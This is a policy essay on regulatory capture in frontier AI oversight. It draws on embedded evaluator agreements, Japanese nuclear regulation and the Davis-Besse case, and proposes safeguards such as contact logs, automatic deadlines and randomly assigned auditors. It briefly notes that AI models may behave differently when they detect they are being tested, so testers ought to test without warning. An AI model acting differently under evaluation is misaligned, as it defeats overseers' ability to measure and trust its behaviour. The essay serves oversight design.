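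Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) quotes the more detailed terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

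The rule on conversations affects dialogue most directly, because it lets OpenAI keep an engineer's private doubt out of Apollo's report by not confirming it. Such a doubt is valuable because the company has not yet adopted it as its official view. OpenAI has a legitimate reason for the rule, since a casual remark may be wrong and the speaker may not know the whole system. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This makes it very hard for an employee to raise a concern privately.

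Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. It said it expects the relationships to deepen.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Software companies commonly ask the same of people who find security flaws, because early publication would help attackers. A delay does more harm if it lasts until after the company has released the model, because the finding can no longer influence the decision to release it.

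Critics have judged the whole programme harshly. Mother Jones called it a far cry from the transparency OpenAI had promised, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. thezvi quotes objections from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during a collaboration with outsiders. Employees who know about those dismissals may say less to assessors, whether or not the dismissals were justified. The same article points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. In the latest complaint, Apollo, one of the assessors, says that OpenAI narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), and researchers at Nightingale think the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding.

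The table below sets out who can refuse whom.

| Overseer | What the developer can refuse | What the overseer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| British and American institutes (government, voluntary) | The test itself, and any change the results suggest | Publish its findings |
| EU AI Office (regulator) | Informal cooperation, but not what the AI Act requires | Demand information, impose fines |
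| METR at Anthropic (private) | Customer data, privileged information, model design; some details in reports | Publish without approval and dispute redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic (private) | Publication | Ask for wider rights later |
| Transluce at OpenAI (private) | Further access, particular staff, results on internal models | Publish the refusals and send full findings to a board committee |
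| Apollo Research at OpenAI (private) | Unapproved interviews, confirmation of what staff said | Explain how refusals limit its conclusions |

### Private assessors are not regulators

Regulatory capture, strictly speaking, cannot happen to METR or Apollo, because they are not regulators and their leniency would not weaken the law. But developers can still influence them. NDTV reports that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. METR and Transluce depend on developers for their next invitation, even where they take no money.

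An assessor's work could affect regulation if a government relied on it. This happened in Japan, where NISA adopted a tsunami method without examining it. Power companies had helped the Society of Civil Engineers produce that method. If Congress or a federal agency accepted reports by private assessors as proof that a developer had met its duties, developers could influence regulation without persuading any official, because they would have helped to choose the assessors, set the scope and remove some of the evidence.

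Private assessors could also strengthen public oversight. They are developing expertise that governments lack and could pass it on to a future regulator. They can embarrass a developer where a polite official might not. Their right to publish refusals is already better than anything NISA gave the public.

### Comparing AI with Japan before 2011

TEPCO's regulators worked under six conditions that made leniency easy. AI shares most of them, though not to the same degree.

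AI overseers depend on developers for information at least as much as nuclear regulators depend on plant operators. Buhl and colleagues think developers will probably keep a large information advantage, because expertise in frontier AI is concentrated in the companies and some of it is practical knowledge that required reports may not convey. But AI is easier to test, since a tester with access to a model can run it thousands of times and produce independent evidence. NISA could not test a plant against a real tsunami, and the NRA has no independent evidence on an applicant's earthquake calculations unless it reruns them.

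This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the developer usually chooses which versions outsiders see. Unlike a seawall, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, as Apollo Research and OpenAI have found in joint work.

The gap between industry and government pay is probably wider in AI than it was in Japan's nuclear sector, where the main problem was that the civil service trained generalists and the agency had too few specialists. Frontier developers compete with one another for the same small group of researchers, and Wills describes the difference from government pay as stark. The bank and patent studies disagreed about whether the hope of an industry job makes officials lenient, so the pay gap is not itself evidence of leniency, but it does make it harder to hire officials who can argue with a developer's engineers. Developers can also hire staff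 away from private assessors, and sometimes try to buy the whole organisation. The Information, as quoted by thezvi, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

Japan had ten regional utilities, and frontier AI has only a handful of developers. Buhl and colleagues count this small number in favour of safety cases, because a regulator with few cases can review each one promptly and thoroughly. But having few developers also means the same people will meet repeatedly, which allows them to build trust or exchange favours.

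The next condition is a government that promotes the industry it oversees. NISA was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The US AI Safety Institute is part of the Commerce Department, and when it published its first test results in 2024, its director spoke of a "mission to fuel continued American innovation while preventing malicious use". A single body can have both aims without being captured, and one congratulatory remark is weak evidence that it has been. Moving the institute out of the department might not change much, because the NSC was also lenient even though it sat outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

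Confidentiality is strict in both cases. NISA kept no records of its tsunami reviews, so outsiders could not know what they were missing, whereas METR, Apollo and Transluce can all disclose that information is missing and how it affects their conclusions. The assessors negotiated this right, and a developer could refuse it next time. It also covers only private assessments, not contacts such as an official's phone call to a developer.

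The last condition is a shared interest in not stopping. Japan's regulators had vouched for the reactors in public and in court, so every stricter rule looked like an admission that they had been wrong. American and British officials have not licensed any AI model, so they have no past approvals to protect. The proposals above would gradually remove this advantage. Once a regulator has accepted a model's safety case, a finding that the model's safeguards don't work also counts against the regulator. The same applies to an assessor that has vouched for a company's tests, although METR published a review alongside its corrected version, which suggests that an organisation can admit it has changed its mind.

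A government may also want AI development to continue for its own reasons, such as economic growth or competition with other countries. Officials could then be lenient without any pressure from developers, as Japan's regulators may have been because of national policy. Carpenter and Moss would not call such leniency capture.

### Where the comparison fails

Japan's utilities each had a regional monopoly, so they had little reason to compete and a strong reason to lobby together through their federation. AI developers, by contrast, are rivals. One company can use another's lax safety as a selling point, and a company that already meets a rule may favor it even if it costs all of them money. A regulator can also compare developers, as NISA could have compared TEPCO with Japan Atomic Power, which waterproofed its buildings without being ordered to. If one developer gives assessors wide access,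 it is harder for another to argue that such access is impossible. Anthropic's arrangement with METR had this effect on the debate about OpenAI.

Rivalry also has drawbacks. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November report because the evidence might help competitors, a concern TEPCO hardly had. Developers in a race also lose more by pausing than a utility with captive customers does. If a supervisor asks one company to wait, the company will argue that the others are not waiting, and it may be correct.

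People move and speak more freely in AI than they did in Japan's nuclear industry, where officials and engineers tended to spend their whole careers in one organisation. Researchers have criticised OpenAI's terms under their own names within days of leaving, whereas TEPCO's tsunami specialists explained what had happened to their estimate only at a trial years after the accident. Employees who can easily find another job are a source of information that no company can fully control, though a confidentiality agreement or dismissal may still silence some of them.

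The relationships between AI developers and their overseers are also much younger. A British nuclear site may deal with its regulator for most of a century, while the first pilots at OpenAI last between six weeks and four months. Short visits leave less time for a shared outlook to form, but also less time for overseers to understand what they are examining, and the visits will become longer if the pilots succeed. Even a short visit may be long enough for capture, since a New York Federal Reserve employee reported seeing it set in within three weeks.

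Finally, critics could hold nuclear regulators to a standard, such as Japan's goal for how rarely a reactor's containment should fail. AI has no agreed measure of safety. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people, but nobody can calculate that probability for a model with any confidence. Without an agreed standard, it is hard to prove that an overseer has been too lenient. The companies' published safety commitments are the closest substitute, so it matters that none of OpenAI's four projects checks them.

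### Accusations of capture in AI policy

Research on capture in AI has so far concentrated on how companies influence lawmakers, because there are few regulators to study. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics and nine mentioned the management of information. Seven mentioned cultural capture through the industry's high status, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

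These numbers are counts of how often experts mentioned a channel of influence, not how often it worked. Carpenter and Moss's test also requires evidence that policy moved away from the public interest, which seventeen interviews cannot provide. The order is still informative. A supervisor in daily contact with developers would be exposed mainly to less visible influence, such as cultural capture and the management of information. But the experts focused mostly on an earlier stage, when companies help decide which risks a supervisor would look for.

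In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators into their offices. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan for stricter oversight "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

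Sacks's phrase fits the older charge that a company wants rules to keep out its rivals, and the plan gives some grounds for that suspicion. Anthropic already has METR in its offices, so a law requiring evaluators would cost it less than it would cost a company that had never let any in. Established developers can also spread the cost of testing over much larger revenues.

The waiting period counts against Sacks's charge of capture. It would bind the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and give those behind them time to catch up, so it would be an odd rule for a leading company to seek. Even when a company would gain from a rule, its support does not prove capture, as Carpenter and Moss argued about the textile firms that stopped opposing the cotton dust rule. To prove the charge, Sacks would have to show that the plan departs from the public interest and does so because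 Anthropic wanted it to.

Even if Amodei's motives are entirely public-spirited, the plan could lead to the other kind of capture. It would put evaluators inside a few powerful companies that know more than the evaluators do. A law that requires companies to let evaluators in doesn't ensure that the evaluators will be willing to say no.

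## Safeguards for AI oversight that relies on dialogue

In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an urgent inspection, even though the agency had an inspector stationed there and the legal power to shut the plant down. The case is a useful test of safeguards because the NRC already had the access and authority that many people want for AI supervisors.

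After cracked tubes were found on another reactor's lid, the NRC asked the operators of similar plants to inspect theirs by 31 December 2001 or justify waiting. Inspecting meant stopping the reactor, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes what followed. In September, NRC staff judged that the plant would meet only one of five safety principles if it kept running, and the agency later drafted a shutdown order. In late November, officials told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade them not to issue it. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to stop the reactor on 16 February and take a few precautions until then. It would lower the operating temperature by seven degrees Fahrenheit, which one NRC official considered "window dressing", and dedicate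 an operator to starting the emergency cooling, though that operator turned out to have other duties. The NRC accepted within days.

In March 2002 the company found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor's steel lid. Acid had eaten through to a thin inner lining, which had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had given way and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

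According to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*, the NRC's Inspector General found that officials had "strong justification" to order an early shutdown and concluded that they let the plant keep running largely to save FirstEnergy money. The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that one of the report's five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". GAO could not settle the dispute because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting at which it made the decision and gave its reasons only a year later.

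### Minutes, reasons and deadlines

Records of a regulator's contact with developers would let an auditor tell whether a decision was made honestly or resulted from capture. An AI regulator could log every meeting, call and message with a developer within two days, stating who took part, what the developer asked for and what the official answered. It would publish the log, except for sensitive entries, which it would give to a legislative committee.

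The evidence that records change regulators' behaviour is indirect. A 1989 law required American bank regulators to publish their enforcement orders (Chicago Booth, *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*). Kleymenova and Tomy (*Observing Enforcement*, 2022) found that the regulators then issued more orders and intervened sooner. The law followed a wave of bank failures, so regulators might have become stricter anyway. But they acted sooner and more often in counties where more people read newspapers, which suggests that publicity had some effect.

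Keeping minutes takes staff time, though probably not much money. Officials at the OCC, the national bank regulator, told GAO that they had identified no extra cost or storage problem from keeping drafts instead of deleting them. One regional Federal Reserve Bank already sends a scribe to the sessions where examiners discuss their findings. A more serious worry is that the important discussions will move off the record. A regulator can discourage this by declaring that a developer may not rely on any advice missing from the log. This gives the developer its own reason to want a complete record, although the rule would not stop a favour that both sides want to hide.

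Written reasons guard against quiet waivers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), which draws partly on Fukushima, recommends that AI developers document how they trade off risks and why. A regulator could document its own trade-offs in the same way before any waiver or delay takes effect, and record which of its staff disagreed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance already required such a record in 2001, but the agency did not follow it, so a waiver without written reasons should be void.

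Giving reasons for each decision takes little effort, but the reasons can turn into boilerplate. Kleymenova and Tomy found that bank orders became longer and more formulaic once the public could read them. Requiring regulators to compare each decision with a published standard can limit this. The NRC had estimated that seven more weeks of operation would add a 1 in 200,000 chance of core damage, ten times the level its guidance treated as unacceptable for relaxing a technical requirement. Officials later argued that the period was short and that they had tolerated higher risks elsewhere. That may be a fair argument, but a regulator ought to make it before deciding.

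Automatic deadlines address a different weakness, which is that delay usually favours the company. TEPCO let its back-check slip for years while its reactors ran. At Davis-Besse, the NRC believed it needed proof of a leak to order a shutdown, but it could get that proof only by shutting the plant down. Under an automatic deadline, a developer's permission to release a model, or to keep using it internally, would lapse on a set date unless the required test results had arrived. The company would then have to persuade the regulator to act, and would no longer benefit if officials did nothing.

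The best evidence for automatic deadlines is the Japanese regulator's refusal to extend one in 2019, which stopped two reactors the next year. Bank regulators also seem to lack triggers for action more than knowledge, since *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), a slide presentation, reports that bank closures almost never surprise the supervisors. But an automatic deadline can cost a developer weeks of sales because of an innocent fault, and the developer may be tempted to hurry a test or falsify the result to meet it. The regulator should therefore be able to grant extensions, in writing and with conditions, and should check some of the results itself.

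It also matters who grants an extension. NRC staff spent about two months questioning FirstEnergy over its risk estimate and then helped to judge its offer. An AI regulator could have one team advise developers informally and leave decisions to a small panel that meets developers only on the record. There is little evidence for this separation, which would also divide a scarce group of experts. If the panel relied on the advisers' summary, it might also adopt any bias in it. To reduce that risk, the panel should read the developer's original submission and speak to dissenting staff.

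### An experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

AI developers now choose most of their outside assessors. The strongest evidence that this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a firm they hire and pay. On paper the system had strong safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence.

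Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. Over two years they studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, 233 of them under the new system and 240 under the old one, and chose between the two at random. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept.
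- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was too little to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The study calls these visits backchecks, but they are unrelated to the Japanese reassessments of the same name.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

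Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the pollution standard, and many reported readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

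The experiment tested the four parts as a package and cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can still pay an assigned auditor on the side, and if plants choose their auditors, auditors can still win business through a reputation for leniency. Under the old system, a limit on consecutive years, a form of rotation, did not keep auditors honest when the plant still did the hiring.

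AI developers could pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would assign evaluators at random for a fixed fee and repeat some of their tests. If a developer submitted five false results and the regulator repeated 20% of all results at random, the regulator would have about a two in three chance of repeating at least one of the false ones.

The comparison with Gujarat has limits. Pollution can be measured against a legal standard, but two careful teams may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so a random draw may pick one with a conflict of interest. Developers might also cooperate less with an evaluator they did not choose. In Gujarat, plants with assigned auditors submitted reports about as often as other plants, but an AI evaluator needs much more access than a day at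 a chimney, and the law would have to guarantee it.

### The regulator's own testers

Someone independent of the developer has to repeat the tests, or the regulator gains nothing. At Hamaoka, the Japanese regulator had only what the company chose to submit. An AI regulator would need testers, computing power and access to the exact model version the developer plans to release. It should choose some tests without warning, since a model may behave differently when it detects a test. It should also not exempt developers it trusts. While FirstEnergy's reactor lid was corroding, the NRC rated the company a "good performer" and therefore inspected it less and asked fewer questions.

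Access is of little use without expertise. Davis-Besse's resident inspectors had seen acid deposits on the reactor lid but did not know that they could signal a serious problem. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) measures what first-hand examination adds, using 25,245 examinations of American bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. A model using earlier ratings and public data explained 70–80% of the variation in examiners' ratings. Ratings departed further from the model's prediction when examiners worked on site or had an office nearby. The on-site effect was small, at 0.027 of a rating grade, and mostly appeared at privately held banks, about which outsiders know less. Developers resemble those banks in that they disclose little about unreleased AI models.

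A levy on developers could fund a special salary scale to narrow the pay gap with industry. A regulator overseeing a handful of companies needs dozens of staff on that scale, not thousands. Higher pay is not a safeguard on its own, though. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

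### Comparing developers and adding a second reviewer

A regulator that questions one company at a time cannot easily tell whether an answer is typical, and the company may resent being singled out. After the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors made more use of horizontal examinations, which look at one issue across several banks. An AI regulator could likewise ask every frontier developer on the same day which safety tests it shortened before its last release. Because all of them would get the same question, each would have less reason to take offense or punish the official who asked.

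The NRC's 2001 request to many plants produced useful information. All six other reactors built by Davis-Besse's manufacturer turned out to have cracked tubes and leaks, so the NRC had good reason to suspect Davis-Besse, but it still gave way. Asking many companies the same questions helps inform a regulator but does not ensure that it acts on the answers.

A regulator can also leak one developer's method to a rival through a follow-up question. Developers may object that their systems differ too much for one questionnaire, which is a good reason to ask about decisions and results, such as who approved a release and what the tests found, and leave technical details for separate meetings.

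A second reviewer provides a check on the regulator. American law provides a natural test of this, because state and federal examiners take turns examining the same bank on a fixed schedule. Neither the bank nor the agencies choose who comes next, so differences in the ratings mostly reflect the examiners. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that the two kinds of examiner applied identical rules inconsistently. According to Seru, in *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*, federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. The comparison shows that an agency's leniency can go unnoticed until another agency examines the same company, though it does not show which side was right.

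Two agencies could take turns reviewing each AI developer's releases. Developers would answer many questions twice, and one more organisation would hold their secrets. Japan's NSC, which was meant to double-check NISA, shows that a second body can be as lenient as the first. A second reviewer needs to gather its own evidence, and a fixed timetable should assign each release to one agency so that neither assumes the other has done the work.

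### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation is meant to end relationships before officials start to value them more than the job. The OCC moves the examiner in charge of a large bank to another bank every five years and requires team leaders to change positions every ten years. It has no rotation requirement for deputy comptrollers, who each oversee a group of large banks. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* describes a similar gap at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, where examiners in charge rotate but some case managers do not. Examiners there told GAO that managers had overridden their assessments without consulting them.

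The evidence for rotating individual officials is much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. The alternating bank examinations test a change of agency, which changes the examiners' employer and incentives as well as the examiners themselves. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that some examiners are persistently tougher than others across the banks they rate, so rotation would limit how long a bank keeps a lenient examiner, but also how long it keeps a strict one. Rotation also can't correct an agency that becomes lenient as a whole. Average strictness was lowest during the global financial crisis, peaked in 2014, and fell again before the bank failures of 2023.

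When officials rotate, the regulator also loses knowledge. In research that Beyhaghi and colleagues cite, oversight weakened and banks took more risk after regulators closed nearby offices and examiners had to work from further away. Because there are only a few frontier developers, rotation also sends officials who know one company's secrets to work on its rivals. A regulator could rotate the lead official every three years and keep technical specialists in place for longer, with a few months' overlap at each handover.

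Cooling-off periods are meant to keep regulators from being influenced by the hope of a job in the industry they oversee. American law mostly lets former officials take such jobs but restricts what they may do in them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*, former officials may never represent a private party on a specific matter they handled in government, and senior officials may not lobby their old department for one year, or two at the highest ranks. A rule for AI would have to go further and bar officials from taking these jobs for a time.

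*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) is the closest test of such rules. Some American restrictions on work after leaving government apply only to employees whose base salary exceeds a threshold. In payroll data on 22 million federal employees, salaries bunched just below that threshold, mainly at agencies with broad regulatory powers. Some regulators apparently gave up pay to keep their private job prospects open. This shows how much they value those prospects, but not what they do for the companies in return.

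According to estimates reported by Drexel LeBow, a business school, removing all cooling-off restrictions would increase leniency by almost 3%, while tightening them would shrink the supply of government workers by only 0.14%. The rules therefore seem to reduce leniency a little without deterring many people from government work. They may deter more people in AI, where officials would have to postpone unusually large private salaries.

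Officials have long objected that restricting regulators' later jobs in industry drives good people away. In 1934, when a US senator proposed to ban bank examiners from taking jobs at banks, an examiner testified that it would ruin examiners' morale, and the senator eventually dropped the proposal. A regulator could answer the objection by continuing to pay people during a cooling-off period. It must also find out where they go. In 2020 GAO found that the FDA had no process for collecting information about departing employees' next jobs, which made it harder to know whose past work to review.

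### Outsiders, employees and promoting ministries

When only the company and the regulator are in the room, nobody speaks for the people who bear the risk. A university laboratory, trade union or consumer group with security-cleared staff could read an AI regulator's files and challenge its decisions, as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. The evidence for this is slight. The effect of newspapers on bank regulators offers some indirect support, and in 2022 a campaign group's leaked documents exposed unrecorded meetings at Japan's new regulator. An outside group with this access may leak, or depend on money from a developer or its rival, and developers may speak less freely in front of it. If the group instead received the file after each decision and could demand that the regulator reconsider, developers would speak more freely than if it attended every meeting, but it would be a weaker check.

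Employees can reveal what a company keeps from visitors. At Hamaoka, it took a whistleblower to expose the falsified data. An AI regulator should let staff and contractors contact it directly, without telling their employer, and have the power to punish retaliation. Under OpenAI's current terms with Apollo Research, by contrast, the company approves who may talk. Davis-Besse had its own programme for employees' safety concerns, but inspectors had not examined it properly, so the NRC did not know about the programme's weaknesses.

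Protected reporting takes few resources, although the regulator has to investigate before it acts because some reports will be mistaken or malicious. It can also be slow to expose misconduct. The falsification at Hamaoka began about 13 years before the whistleblower reported it. The regulator's own staff need protection too. OCC examiners who disagree with a decision can appeal to an ombudsman outside their chain of command, but they cannot do so anonymously.

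Of the safeguards here, separating the regulator from ministries that promote AI has the weakest evidence, since the NSC was lenient even though it was outside such a ministry. A separate regulator also loses influence inside government and easy access to the ministry's experts, and ministers can still press it through its budget and appointments. Separation is still worthwhile because it stops a minister who wants a model released from simply ordering the regulator to allow it. The regulator should also log its contacts with the promoting ministries, a measure Japan added only after the leak.

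### Candour and publicity

Many of these safeguards depend on outsiders seeing the record, but people who expect that may withhold information the regulator needs. Developers may want secrecy because an engineer's doubts could embarrass the company, or because technical details could help a competitor or an attacker. Only the second reason justifies keeping information from the public permanently, but a developer can easily claim it when the real concern is embarrassment.

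Kleymenova and Tomy found that once bank regulators had to publish their orders, they relied more on publicly observable signals, perhaps because these were easier to defend. If a publication requirement had the same effect on an AI regulator, the regulator would act on published test scores and neglect the private doubts that are the main reason for dialogue.

Delayed publication would make the record public after a fixed period, such as a year. This suits commercial secrets, because AI methods become outdated quickly, but not instructions for misuse, which may stay dangerous. It cannot inform the public about a current AI release. It can restrain officials if the delay is shorter than their usual time in the post, because they would have to answer for their decisions while still in the job.

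Sealed records would go in full to a legislative committee, an auditor or a court, which would open them after an accident or a complaint. This protects candour best, but it relies on someone wanting to look. An auditor could open a random tenth of the files every year, so officials could not count on theirs staying sealed. Sealing is useless if officials write little down, which GAO found had happened at the OCC. A sealed archive is also a target for hackers. Wills warns that supervisors' access to company information could attract them, so the most sensitive material should stay on the developer's premises under the regulator's lock.

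The third arrangement changes who decides what to redact. At present the developer decides, as Anthropic did with METR's November report. Instead, the developer could propose each cut and give a reason, and a security-cleared official or retired judge could decide. That person would need technical advice and would tend to cut too much, because they would be blamed for a harmful disclosure but rarely for an unnecessary redaction. Publishing the number of cuts and the reason for each would let readers see when this was happening.

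Each arrangement suits a different part of the record. The regulator could immediately publish that a contact took place, who attended and what the developer requested. It could seal engineers' remarks with the names removed, send disputed passages of its reasons to the independent redactor, and release the rest after a year. Some developers would make fewer requests because these would become public immediately, but that would be a real loss only if the regulator learns much from the requests themselves.

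### A request to postpone a test

Suppose a law forbids a developer from releasing a model until the regulator has seen test results showing whether it can break into computer networks without human help. Ten days before the launch, a fault ruins the test, and repeating it will take three weeks. The developer's head of safety phones the company's supervisor at the regulator, whom she has known for two years. She says that the last model passed easily and a rival is about to launch, and asks whether the results can arrive 11 days after the release.

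The supervisor thinks her request is reasonable, and it may be. Without safeguards, he tells her he has no objection, and neither of them writes it down. The model goes on sale. The repeated test then shows that it can break into two of 12 practice networks, while its predecessor could break into none. Withdrawing the model would now disrupt thousands of customers and expose the supervisor's decision, so he accepts the developer's offer to add a filter. Before the next release, she asks for the same favour and reminds him that it caused no trouble last time.

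With the safeguards, the supervisor explains the procedure, declines to give a view and logs the call. The public can see from the log that the developer has asked to postpone a test. Because the model is not approved until the results arrive, the launch cannot go ahead unless somebody decides otherwise. The developer applies in writing to a panel that has not dealt with it before. The panel asks every developer whether the same fault has affected its tests, while the regulator's own testers spend four days on a shorter version of the test and find that the model breaks into one network out of six. The panel refuses a general release, lets 200 vetted security companies use the model until the full results come in, and explains its decision on one page. When the full test confirms the problem, the developer strengthens the model's protections and launches five weeks late.

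Those five weeks may be worth a lot of money, and the rival gains customers. The rival also learned from the log that a launch was close. If the short test had found nothing, the panel might well have allowed the launch on the original date, with a written deadline for the full results. The developer would have lost very little, and the next supervisor would know what evidence the panel had based its decision on.

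### If only a few safeguards are possible

The most important safeguards in the invented case are the automatic stop and the rule that someone outside the dialogue must give written reasons for lifting it. They work even if the supervisor is friendly, busy or convinced by the developer, because no one can grant a delay by saying nothing. Under the same rules, FirstEnergy would have had to justify running the Davis-Besse reactor after December, and the NRC would not have needed proof of a leak to shut it down.

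Repeat tests by people whom the developer neither chooses nor pays come second. They have the strongest experimental support and, apart from whistleblowing, are the only safeguard here likely to expose false evidence. They also need to accompany the automatic stop, because it gives a developer a new reason to falsify a late test. A public log of requests is a good third choice because it costs little and nobody can check whether the first two safeguards are working without it. Protected reporting would come fourth, since it is also inexpensive and uncovered the fraud at Hamaoka.

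Rotation, cooling-off periods and a separate ministry can come later. Their measured effects are small or uncertain, and moving experts around or discouraging them from joining would do the most harm at a new regulator with only a few dozen. A second agency and full access for outside groups could do more good, but they would also spread dangerous information more widely, so they should follow once the regulator has shown that it can protect its own files.

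The automatic stop requires a law that the United States does not have, but central payment is possible without one. The six American companies that agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026 could pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign the auditors.
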